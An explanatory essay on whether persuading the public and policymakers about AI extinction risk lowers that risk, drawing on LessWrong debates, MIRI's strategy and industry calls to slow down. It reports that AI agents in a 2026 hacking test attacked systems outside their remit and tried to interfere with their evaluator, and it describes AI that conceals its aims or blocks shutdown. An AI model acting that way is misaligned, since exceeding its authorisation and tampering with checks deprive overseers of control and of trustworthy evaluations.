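# Can persuading the public and governments to care about AI risk make AI safer?

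## The question and how it arose

Outreach about AI risk is the effort to convince people outside the field that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Campaigners and their critics call this danger AI risk and distinguish it from other harms such as fraud or job losses. Outreach takes two main forms. In mass persuasion, campaigners try to change what the general public believes about AI risk and how much it cares. In policymaker persuasion, they try to do the same with legislators, ministers and civil servants, usually in direct meetings. Supporters hope that a worried public and worried governments will make companies slow down or build more carefully. Some people who share the fear doubt the strategy because they expect many of the newly convinced to act in ways that increase the danger.

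### The fear and the people who first held it

The worry starts with how companies make AI systems. Engineers train a modern system rather than write the rules by which it produces answers. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a large network until the system scores well on tasks the engineers have chosen. They can measure the scores, but they cannot tell from the numbers what the system would do in situations that training did not cover, so it may end up pursuing something they never intended. People notice and fix such a fault in a weak system, but they might not get the chance with superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because a system that plans better than its makers could conceal its aims or stop them from switching it off.

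This concern is common among specialists, though far from universal. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reported that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates are opinions about machines that nobody has built, so they are weak evidence about the size of the danger but better evidence that the fear had spread well beyond a fringe.

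Much of the early concern about AI risk developed in the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a web forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for essays on how to reason well. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and have their own forum. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on making superintelligence safe. People in these communities highly value epistemic skill, the ability to form accurate beliefs, act on them consistently and revise them when the evidence changes. They often doubt outreach because they doubt that enough outsiders have this skill.

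### From hearing the message to lowering the risk

Outreach can make AI safer only if five things happen in turn. People have to hear the message, believe it, rank it high among their concerns, and act on it. Then the action has to lower the risk.

Persuading people that AI is risky does not always lead them to act, as Grace had seen. Strangers she talked to, including a make-up artist and many Uber drivers, were sometimes already fairly worried about advanced AI, but most people did not seem to consider it the world's most pressing problem. Others accepted the argument intellectually but had not changed what they did. She thought it would be easy to help such people act, which may be true, but her evidence was her own conversations.

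A campaign wastes its effort if people ignore the message or believe it and do nothing, but it does damage if they act in ways that raise the risk. That damage grows as the campaign gets better at reaching people, persuading them and getting them to act. Suppose a campaign reaches 800 of a country's 1,000 most influential officials. Half of those 800 believe the message, a quarter of the believers make it a priority, and half of that group act, which makes 50 officials. If 30 of them each lower the risk by one unit and 20 each raise it by two, the country ends up ten units worse off, although the organisers can show excellent results for reach, belief and action. If all 800 had believed the message, twice as many officials would have acted and the harm would have doubled.

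A sincere believer could be among the 20. A defence minister might hear the warnings, become convinced that superintelligence is possible and near, and care enough to act. But he may decide that his country must have it before a rival does, and fund a crash programme that leaves little time for safety work.

Real cases are harder to judge. Grace observed that many people from the AI safety community had gone into building more capable AI, some of them as heads of companies. Dario Amodei, who worked on AI's dangers as early as 2016 and now runs the AI company Anthropic, defends that choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a careful company at the front of the field pulls its rivals towards better practice and so lowers the total risk, though he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Someone who gives more weight to the acceleration will conclude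 that concern about AI risk made matters worse by leading to the founding of Anthropic. Both views start from the same facts, and no one can observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

### Why early advocates held back

For years the prevailing view among people working on AI safety was that they should not do public outreach. In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2017) described a consensus he had encountered that only research was useful for the time being and that even approaching elites should wait. He had asked on his blog why people held this view, and he collected the replies.

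One reply was that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe, so advocates had no sound policy to ask governments for. Another was that clumsy regulation might restrict conscientious developers and leave the field to careless ones, much as industries move to countries with laxer rules. A third was that climate change was already happening, whereas the problems of AI safety lay almost entirely in the future, so campaigning on them in 2017 was like campaigning on the climate in 1900. Freitas-Groff had also become unsure how harmful autonomous weapons would be, which weakened the case for starting with a ban on them.

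He was only partly persuaded. Some goals seemed achievable to him, such as more coordination among the main developers and rules for weapons that already existed, and he thought that institutions set up early might prove useful later. He also did not accept that talking to the public must backfire. He thought that confrontational campaigning polarises people but that careful, friendly campaigning need not. He offered no data for this, and by his account his correspondents offered none for their side.

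Two of the replies, the lack of a policy to ask for and the comparison with 1900, were reasons to wait. They become weaker as the technology arrives and researchers draft proposals. The worry that lawmakers will hold back the wrong developers does not depend on timing.

At about the same time, people on LessWrong discussed a separate reason for caution, the fear of an arms race. One poster suggested, though he was not sure he believed it, that no government would compete to build dangerous AI as long as the public associated it with the *Terminator* films. Once politicians took seriously the idea that whoever built it first could take over the world, they would race, and safety researchers would have less time. Others replied that campaigners were publicizing the danger of AI rather than the power it could bring, and that alarmed leaders might just as easily cooperate.

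By 2022 the list of objections had grown, and Grace gathered the reasons she had heard against slowing AI down, several of them from the blogger Scott Alexander. One was that pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the friendliest, most careful companies, leaving the lead to others. Another was that it would offend AI developers whose goodwill the safety community needed. Some people told her that regulators were too ignorant to regulate well, and some that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors, let alone any real fraction of humanity. This last reason is hard to reconcile with the arms-race fear, since a message that nobody believes cannot start a race. Both could hold only if governments believed that AI was powerful but disregarded the warning that it was dangerous.

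### The exchange of December 2022

Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022, after months of asking people why those who feared AI so rarely thought about slowing it down. In a mock conversation near the start, a group declares that AI might kill everyone and resolves to design a godlike, perfectly good AI. It gives up fifteen years later. When somebody then suggests stopping the construction of dangerous AI, the group objects that this would mean coordinating many people, and says that it may be arrogant, but "we aren't delusional". Grace complained that her colleagues met enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated political ones as a reason not to begin. One measure she wanted them to consider was spreading the word that AI was becoming dangerous.

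The dispute over outsiders broke out in the comments on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, a researcher who left MIRI around 2017 to return to academia, wrote that he had been telling the community ever since that ordinary people easily understand the case for AI risk. He said people on the forum had reacted badly to the suggestion of working with them. He asked whether the community had discounted outsiders for so long that it had talked itself into needlessly drastic plans, specifically the "pivotal act", in which a small group uses a very powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

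Oliver Habryka, one of the people who run LessWrong, rejected Critch's description. He replied that outsiders might of course recognise the risk, but many of them then seemed to go into research that made AI more powerful. He also had less hope of coordinating with the wider world because of the pandemic and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a prominent effective altruist. A participant who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also thought Critch was being unfair, since the whole field of AI governance was based on the idea that outsiders were worth working with. Critch answered that he had heard a dozen or more influential members of the community treat people in that field as deluded.

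Others argued about how governments would respond. Critch had quoted John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, who had earlier asked why governments would jointly prevent dangerous AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. One commenter replied that American restrictions on selling AI chips to China were a sign that governments already took AI more seriously than pathogens. Another expected governments to react in any case, but thought it very uncertain whether they would react helpfully, harmfully or at random, so he wanted to try to influence them.

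A commenter who had lived and worked among the rationalists, and who admired many people in government, raised what is essentially the competence objection: people who accept AI risk but lack the skill to think it through will often act in ways that increase it. So the main disputants agreed that outsiders could come to fear AI, but disagreed about what they would do as a result.

### From open letters to calls for a slowdown

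This reluctance faded within months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands signed it, though many of them wanted something longer or stricter and signed as a compromise. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) welcomed it in an issue of his widely read weekly digest titled *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence*. Public campaigning followed. PauseAI, a protest group that began the same year, demands an indefinite global pause on developing more capable frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day).

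The danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents attacked systems they had not been told to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of racing. Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the company was open to slowing down, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called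 on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors and that the agents' attack had shown what more capable systems might do. He proposed independent evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

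It is unclear how much credit the campaigners deserve for this change, since the incidents and the resignation coincided with years of advocacy. Amodei may also have had commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Governments were less receptive at first. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold China back. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls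 for AI guardrails in new essay*. He asked for a law that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself, but still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Shortly before, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

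## The case for telling the public and governments plainly

Years before the heads of AI companies began talking about slowing down, a few people in the AI safety community argued that the community should tell everyone what it feared. Most of them expected openness to make AI safer, though they disagreed about how. Some also thought people had a right to hear the warning, whatever its effects.

### An argument that strangers can follow

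Critch thought the case for AI risk could be made in one sentence: machines smarter than people could outwit them and cause them trouble. He had tried it on Uber drivers, academics he happened to meet and strangers at social events, and found they followed it easily. He saw no substantial "inferential gap", which is what rationalists say exists when a listener must learn many intermediate ideas before a conclusion makes sense.

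It mattered to him because of what people plan when they believe nobody else will understand. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), published eight months before his exchange with Habryka, he criticized an argument for a pivotal act that he had heard from dozens of people. They argued that very powerful AI could kill everyone, and that even if the first group to build it made it safe, another group would eventually build one that wasn't. They concluded that the first group should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware, for instance with small drones that attack the chips. Some were joking, but at least a dozen meant it.

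Critch accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion. He wrote that a company building such a powerful system would first develop lesser abilities that most people had not thought possible. The company could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the field. He argued that people who concluded force was necessary had overlooked this option because they assumed technologists must do everything themselves.

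He thought the plan did damage even if nobody carried it out. A company that plans to attack its rivals' computers has to hire people willing to do it, and they will distrust outsiders and eventually one another. When staff change jobs, the rivals hear of the plan, fear for their property and even their safety, and hurry to get there first. By this reasoning, a community that gives up on persuading the public makes AI more dangerous.

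In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described what he wanted instead. He imagined the world needing a network of electromagnetic-pulse devices to disable computers running out-of-control AI. One company imposing the network would alarm everyone, but several states and companies could each design, build or install part of it. Yudkowsky was unimpressed and asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He suggested that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than his own talk of burning the world's AI chips only because it was vaguer.

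A reader of the earlier essay had found a different weakness. This reader wrote that most people who favour a pivotal act are just more pessimistic than Critch about convincing institutions such as the United Nations, and have not made a mistake in logic. Chats with drivers are some evidence that people can hear and believe a simple version of the danger, but to replace a pivotal act, outsiders would also have to treat the danger as a high priority, act on it and regulate well. Critch offered no evidence that they would, and he said he was not predicting success.

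Even belief may be harder to produce than he thought. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* criticises several attempts by insiders to explain AI risk to laypeople, including a summary that did worse than average when researchers tested it. People who know an argument well can explain it badly, even when it is simple. But Critch's comparison with the pivotal act holds even if outsiders are unreliable, as long as they are a better bet than a private plan to sabotage every other AI company.

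### Restraint as ordinary behaviour

Grace disputed the assumption that people always build a technology once there is money in it. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed half a million people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, suspended their own experiments until they had agreed on guidelines. Hardly anyone clones humans or edits babies' genes, though countries never explicitly coordinated on this. When a scientist in China did edit babies' genes, the authorities imprisoned him. Her list also included nuclear power, fracking and genetically modified food.

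Inattention alone can sometimes delay a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

AI Impacts has since collected more cases through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a search for situations in which somebody gave up substantial gains from a technology because of harm that would mostly have fallen on others. One is geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on studies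 of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers.

Grace thought that restraint on dangerous AI might not even require concern for others. Almost nobody eats sand, though no treaty forbids it, because people know it is bad for them. If superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, then building it is a bad choice even for someone who cares only about himself, and spreading good information may achieve much of what coordination would. She allowed that some people would be irrational or have unusual values, but they also face social pressure. Even people who find Victorian dress prettier than modern clothes don't wear it, because it would be odd. Norms about acceptable speech can spread from a small core of believers when others fear criticism for failing to enforce them. Grace expected that concern about AI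 could work the same way, and that governments with similar worries might adopt similar rules without signing an agreement.

The comparison with sand depends on builders believing that the AI they are about to build would probably kill them, and information alone may not convince them of that. A company earns money from every system it sells before the fatal one, and nobody can say in advance which one that will be. A builder who thinks disaster is possible but not probable may decide to take the risk, as Grace's own simple models of a race allow. Her historical cases do not resolve this problem, since in most of them laws or moral objections restrained people from harming others, and the builders were in no special danger themselves. She also looked specifically for cases of restraint, and a search for technologies that people adopted despite warnings would produce a long list too.

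Grace did address the last step, from action to lower risk, which most advocates pass over. She argued that officials can slow AI down without understanding it, because ignorant regulation slows things down every day, usually by accident. People who disliked genetic engineering held it back without knowing how it works. Obstructing something generally takes far less understanding than making it run well. If slower progress is safer, this is a good answer to anyone who worries about clumsy regulators. But it does not help with officials who react to the danger by trying to build the technology first.

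She also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Amodei was already worried in 2016, and a decade later he announced a delay of at least six weeks.

### Pressure from outside

In 2023 most people who worked on the politics of AI risk did so quietly, by advising officials or taking jobs in government and AI companies. Holly Elmore, who had come to AI from the animal welfare movement and had begun to organise protests for an indefinite global pause, thought they were neglecting half of the available methods. She argued that people who negotiate inside an institution get more when others press from outside, because companies make voluntary commitments more readily when the alternative is worse for them. In the animal movement, for example, the Good Food Institute applauds the meat producer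 Tyson Foods for investing in a substitute for farmed meat, while the Humane League campaigns against the same company on social media.

She expected the same to happen with AI. Outside evaluators at that time had to worry that companies would refuse them access to new models, but with a suspicious public watching, companies might beg to be evaluated. Legislators who wanted strict rules would have voters' support against industry lobbyists. Public campaigning was also cheap, and it drew on people who would never do technical research. She added that if safety advocates stayed silent, the public would hear about AI from the industry instead.

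Elmore cited campaigns that had worked, including those for women's suffrage, against drunk driving and for the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. Prohibition is an awkward example because the country repealed it in 1933, after campaigners had got it into the Constitution. But Elmore claimed only that advocacy can bring about the change it aims at, whether or not that change is good, and her examples support no more than that.

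So a great deal depends on what campaigners ask for. Holly Elmore explained why she chose "Pause AI" to Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, in a 2023 conversation published on LessWrong as jacobjacob's *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. She argued that campaigners can use only a few words and can't control how people interpret them. "Align AI", meaning that AI should pursue what its makers intend, is hard to explain, and someone who misunderstands it may end up supporting the opposite of what the campaigner wanted, such as work that makes AI more powerful. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. But someone who only half listens to "Pause AI" will still gather that AI is dangerous and that people can do something about it without building more of it. Elmore also wanted companies to have to show that a system is safe before they build it, whereas at present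 critics have to show that it is dangerous.

Miles had attended a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco with a sign that read "Careful Now", because he was not sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse. He thought people might take "pause" to include narrow AI systems that were safe and could save lives. Elmore replied that she did want to pause deployment as well as development. Miles agreed that pausing would be better than not pausing, but he still doubted that *advocating* a pause would make the world better, because politics seemed to him so chaotic that actions often have the opposite of their intended effect. He also noted that it is hard to tell people to take very advanced AI seriously without telling them that it is possible and very powerful. One of Elmore's fellow organisers was unsure about the pause but confident about campaigning for it.

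Elmore is right only if public concern is strong enough to move politicians and the pause they adopt reduces the danger. As evidence of concern, she cited a series of polls in which most Americans favoured going slowly. But answering a poll takes little effort, and these polls did not establish whether AI risk is salient enough to affect how people vote and what they pay attention to.

She conceded that a pause carries a serious risk. If governments limit the computing power that companies may use to train AI, researchers can still improve their methods. Once the limit is lifted or broken, the next large training run could then produce a sudden leap, perhaps to a system that nobody can control. She proposed tighter control of chip production or a gradual, scheduled increase in the limit, and judged that the time gained for safety research would be worth the risk. But that judgement assumes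 a well-run pause, and an easily understood slogan does not ensure that legislators will design one.

### Naming the danger in full

In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would try to persuade policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. That May, its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, explained the reasoning in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024). Lawmakers trade concessions to form coalitions, and she expected this process to weaken most AI bills into ineffective compromises. She thought lawmakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

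Until then MIRI had a smaller request, an "off-switch". Duleba used the term for international controls on computing power and working procedures that would let governments and companies halt dangerous development if they later decided to. She wrote that it would be tragic never to build superintelligence, but that MIRI wanted people to build it only once they know how to do so safely.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, to build up credibility and not lose it by sounding strange. She gave three reasons for ignoring them. Many other organisations were already being diplomatic, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. Audiences also notice when a speaker is trying to manage their reactions. Most importantly, a mild warning could not motivate measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wanted. This last point is hard to rebut, since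 a legislator who has heard only about biased algorithms has no reason to consider a worldwide shutdown.

MIRI aimed first at policymakers and their staff, then at the people they go to for advice, particularly those with experience in national security. It also wanted to reach the public, because elected politicians like to please their constituents, and technical experts, because they could find errors in its reasoning. It left protests and frightening demonstrations of AI to others. Duleba acknowledged that in the short term people might take MIRI less seriously or stop inviting it, and that it was probably making some mistakes. She did not consider that a government might understand the danger and still want to build superintelligence before its rivals. Her reasons support her claim that lawmakers will pass good laws only if they understand the danger, but she gave no reason to think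 that understanding it would be enough.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of MIRI (2025) argued for bluntness on the grounds that listeners notice whether a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat it accordingly. He meant courage in what people say, not a rude or overconfident tone. A speaker can be courteous to a senator and invite disagreement while still naming what he actually fears. By this standard, someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but talks only about terrorists with bioweapons is not being courageous.

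Soares told a story about a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official, whom they were trying not to alarm, replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might start improving itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could begin in as little as three years. But this was one official at one dinner, and people sometimes told Soares that officials were probably just saying what their supporters wanted to hear. Briefings such as those the campaign group ControlAI gives to legislators are a better test.

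Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, drew opposite lessons from its failure. By Soares's account, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. They did not go that far, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. His friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He argued that politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a young industry, and that a bill asking for annual reports hardly suggested that its supporters thought everyone would die. He conceded that the episode fitted both views and so did not show which was right.

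More evidence came from the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares and Yudkowsky published in September 2025. The book makes the argument of its title to a general audience, and MIRI's strategy had called for a short book of this kind. Before publication, Soares and Yudkowsky asked prominent people for endorsements, and Soares was surprised by how many agreed. Of about seven national security professionals, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also reached people through distant personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry, and most of that group gave a solid endorsement. Even the friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what it was acceptable to say.

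Soares was fairly open about how selective the endorsements were. Famous people whom the authors emailed without an introduction seldom replied. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The authors tried to keep a table of all their attempts, but it became too chaotic, so there is no overall response rate. Nobody sent a more cautious book to similar people for comparison, so there is no way to tell how much of the praise was due to bluntness. The endorsements do show that some influential people outside AI will publicly call extinction a serious subject, which many advocates would have doubted in 2017.

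They show little about whether people will act. Several members of Congress praised the book privately, but when Soares wrote, none would do so publicly. Vice-President J. D. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI development. When an interviewer asked whether the American government could pause if AI were getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up enslaved to AI that China controlled. Some of Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, while Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real issues. Both readings are fair, but Vance understood much of the argument and still did not commit to a pause.

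Some readers liked the advice but didn't accept the message that came with it. One pointed out that a person who thinks extinction is possible but far from certain can say so just as plainly. Another found it annoying when speakers treat a contentious claim as obvious, and advised them to signal which parts they expect the listener to doubt. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what the listener believes, and said he didn't want anyone to pretend to be certain. This makes his advice easier to accept, and it means candour can be valuable even if MIRI's forecast is wrong.

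### A right to know and to decide

These arguments could all fail if outreach turned out to make AI more dangerous. Another argument does not depend on results in the same way. If companies are risking everyone's lives, everyone is entitled to know and to have a say. Grace came close to this argument when she answered the complaint that campaigning for slower AI would betray friends in the industry. She wrote that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so demanding more caution does not deprive them of anything they were owed.

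Elmore felt it was wrong to keep warnings from the public when the experts were not on course to solve the problem themselves. In her dialogue with Miles, she said the stakeholders were everyone on Earth and that most people would rather avoid this kind of gamble. According to a note in the transcript, the polls she had in mind covered only Americans.

People have made similar claims about technology in general. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* says that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, were less afraid of the machines than of their economic effects and of who controlled the terms for introducing them. The essay is about work and power, not extinction, but the risk of extinction makes the claim stronger because nobody can opt out of it, move away from it or be compensated afterwards.

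The argument still depends on the danger being real enough to require people's consent, and on telling them giving them some influence over what happens. The second is doubtful for most of the world's population, who cannot vote in the United States or China. Respecting people's right to decide also means accepting that an informed public might choose to go ahead. MIRI, by contrast, hoped that popular demand would push politicians towards a shutdown, and it thought it useful to have its proposals discussed even if they were not universally popular.

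The democratic argument supports only the first of the five steps, that people should hear the message. It gives no reason to expect that they will believe it, give it high priority or act on it, or that their actions will lower the risk. Its supporters can reply that it was never meant to, just as a doctor tells a patient the diagnosis even if the patient may react foolishly. But a patient who reacts foolishly mostly harms himself, while a government that reacts foolishly to AI risk could endanger billions of people who would have chosen differently. If there were good evidence that a warning would cause such a reaction, people's right to hear it would conflict with their safety.

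Without such evidence, the case for secrecy is weak, because a small group that keeps quiet for strategic reasons is deciding for everyone else. Miles had doubts about advocacy, but he felt that someone who makes things worse by saying what he believes is in a much better moral position than someone who makes things worse by scheming. His argument supports honest warnings that include the speaker's doubts, but not a campaign that picks whichever message frightens people most.

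## The objection that persuaded people will do harm

People's right to hear a warning conflicts with their safety only if the warning leads enough of them to do harm. According to the competence objection, it would, because people who accept AI risk but lack epistemic skill will often increase that risk. The commenter who had lived and worked among the rationalists stated this view most fully, in a long reply to Critch in the LessWrong exchange of December 2022.

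The commenter agreed with Critch that most people can easily understand why AI might be risky. The biggest source of the commenter's own concern was the simple thought that building something far smarter than ourselves seems unsafe. The commenter thought highly of many people outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities, but few outsiders seemed to think in probabilities, change their minds readily, or choose actions because they will work rather than because they look like an honest effort. The commenter worried that people without these habits, once convinced of AI risk, would not act helpfully and could easily make things worse.

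### Why good intentions might not be enough

One of the commenter's reasons was that there are many more ways to make the situation worse than better. Suppose an official wants to slow AI down and bans any training run that costs more than $10 million. Another participant guessed, without much confidence, that such a ban would bring very capable AI slightly sooner, because researchers who could no longer build bigger systems would look for better methods instead. If that is right, the official would do harm despite understanding the main argument, because he missed a less obvious one.

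The number of harmful options is weak evidence that persuaded people will choose badly, since people don't choose at random. Most possible changes to a recipe would ruin the dish, yet cooks often improve recipes. Grace's point that obstruction takes little understanding also weakens this reason, so the commenter needs another one.

The commenter's second reason was that some of the most important considerations are so strange or terrifying that people find it hard to reason about them. Someone who thinks about AI risk has to consider that machines might hide their aims and that everyone they know might die. The commenter thought that people who aren't used to taking such ideas literally may overestimate how much time is left, or underestimate how large and odd the threat is. For example, a minister who expects powerful AI in forty years might fund a long research programme and ignore the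 systems that companies will release next year. That would waste time without adding to the danger, so this reason explains useless action better than harmful action.

The commenter's third reason does explain how persuasion could cause harm. People find it easier to grasp that AI could be enormously important than that it could be dangerous. As Miles noted, it is hard to warn people about superintelligence without also telling them how powerful it would be. Investors who remember only how powerful it would be then have a good reason to build it.

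*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* applies the same idea to the history of the field. The essayist, an outsider who doubts several of the premises behind AI risk, argues that people who warned about superintelligence spread the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful, which inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading AI companies. The essayist expects officials in Washington to draw a similar lesson and develop AI for military purposes.

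### Believing for bad reasons

Critch had been encouraged by how easily his conversations with strangers went. The commenter replied that it is also remarkably easy to convince many people that aliens regularly visit Earth, that the theory of evolution is false, or that lottery tickets are worth buying. A symmetric argument is a means of persuasion that works equally well for true and false conclusions. A frightening film or a celebrity endorsement can be one. People who come to fear AI in this way may be right, but they won't know how the danger would arise, so they will struggle to tell which measures would help.

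The commenter also suspected that most people who hear the case change only what they profess to believe, like someone who agrees that a flood is coming and would be terrible but doesn't move his furniture upstairs. A person with a real and well-founded belief in AI risk would also have answers to the usual objections, such as that superintelligence won't arrive in our lifetimes, that software can't affect the physical world, or that it will be easy to make AI safe. The commenter thought those answers were often less intuitive than the original argument.

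Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote more bluntly that his best case for large-scale outreach was that a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" might slow AI down, and he guessed that such outreach would do more harm than good. Someone on the EA Forum who shared much of his pessimism suggested an argument that non-experts could accept for good reasons. The argument is that companies are trying to build something smarter than humans, the leading experts disagree about the danger, and a needless delay would be a much smaller mistake than extinction. Listeners can check that the experts disagree without knowing how AI works. But the same reasoning would count against any technology that a few experts think could kill everyone, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two AI laws.

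Insiders do not always believe things for the reasons they give, either. In *The problem of graceful deference*, a person who works on AI risk recalls giving an elaborate justification for a line of research, when the main reasons were that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting and the writer knew mathematics. The writer considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on AI risk, but blames this kind of deference for the group putting too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build dangerous AI. If this is right, the community with the most epistemic skill neglected outreach partly because its members were copying one another.

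### People who heard the warning and carried on

The commenter gave several examples of what they saw as bad responses to hearing about AI risk. One was a set of reports from 2016 and 2017 by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy for the White House. The commenter described them as a strange mixture in which AI might matter about as much as mobile phones had, or might end life on Earth. The commenter thought this was mainly because the officials had not really considered that what they wrote might be true.

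The commenter had not read all of the reports, and acknowledged that the officials might have been summarising expert opinion or playing down the threat to avoid an arms race. Another participant remembered that President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about *Superintelligence*, a book on AI risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and had concluded that the threat was not immediate enough to need attention. If so, the officials had considered the warning and set it aside. In each case the example shows inaction, since writing a vague report did not make AI more dangerous.

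The founding of OpenAI in 2015 is a much stronger example. As the commenter understood it, the company was named for its founders' original hope of giving the most advanced AI to everybody. One of them, Elon Musk, said that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could dominate the rest. The commenter thought this plan failed the simplest check, which is to ask what would happen next. If superintelligence can escape its makers' control and everyone has it, then everyone's survival depends on the least careful person.

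Musk's remark was about misuse, however, and the plan makes more sense as an answer to that. Someone who mainly fears that a tyrant or a single company will monopolise AI has a reason to spread it widely. The founders may have reasoned adequately about misuse but neglected the difficulty of controlling AI, which fits the commenter's claim that people grasp AI's power before they grasp that difficulty. OpenAI has since corrected the mistake of giving away its most capable models, but the field still gained a very strong competitor. It is harder to say how much the warnings contributed, because Google had already bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and the technology was becoming profitable enough to attract founders who had never worried about extinction.

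The commenter also mentioned Altman's remark that people must either find a way to build AGI safely or wait for an asteroid to strike. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most things people can do. Altman may have been joking, or using the asteroid to stand for every threat to civilisation. The commenter suspected he meant it literally, and thought someone so confused about relative risks could easily start an organisation to save the world and end up endangering it.

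The commenter was most struck by the survey Grace had cited, in which many machine-learning researchers gave a substantial chance that AI would destroy humanity. These researchers were still working in the field, and the commenter guessed, while admitting that this might be unfair, that most of them had no argument for continuing that even they found convincing. Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, why he continued if he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

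A reader answered that these researchers may want different things from the rationalists. Someone who cares mostly about his own life could rationally accept a real risk of death for a chance at something wonderful. The survey is also a poor guide to how fear affects people's choices, because it questioned people who were active in the field and so missed any researchers who had become frightened and left. Hinton later became one of the best-known scientists to endorse the warnings.

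### Where Habryka thought the converts went

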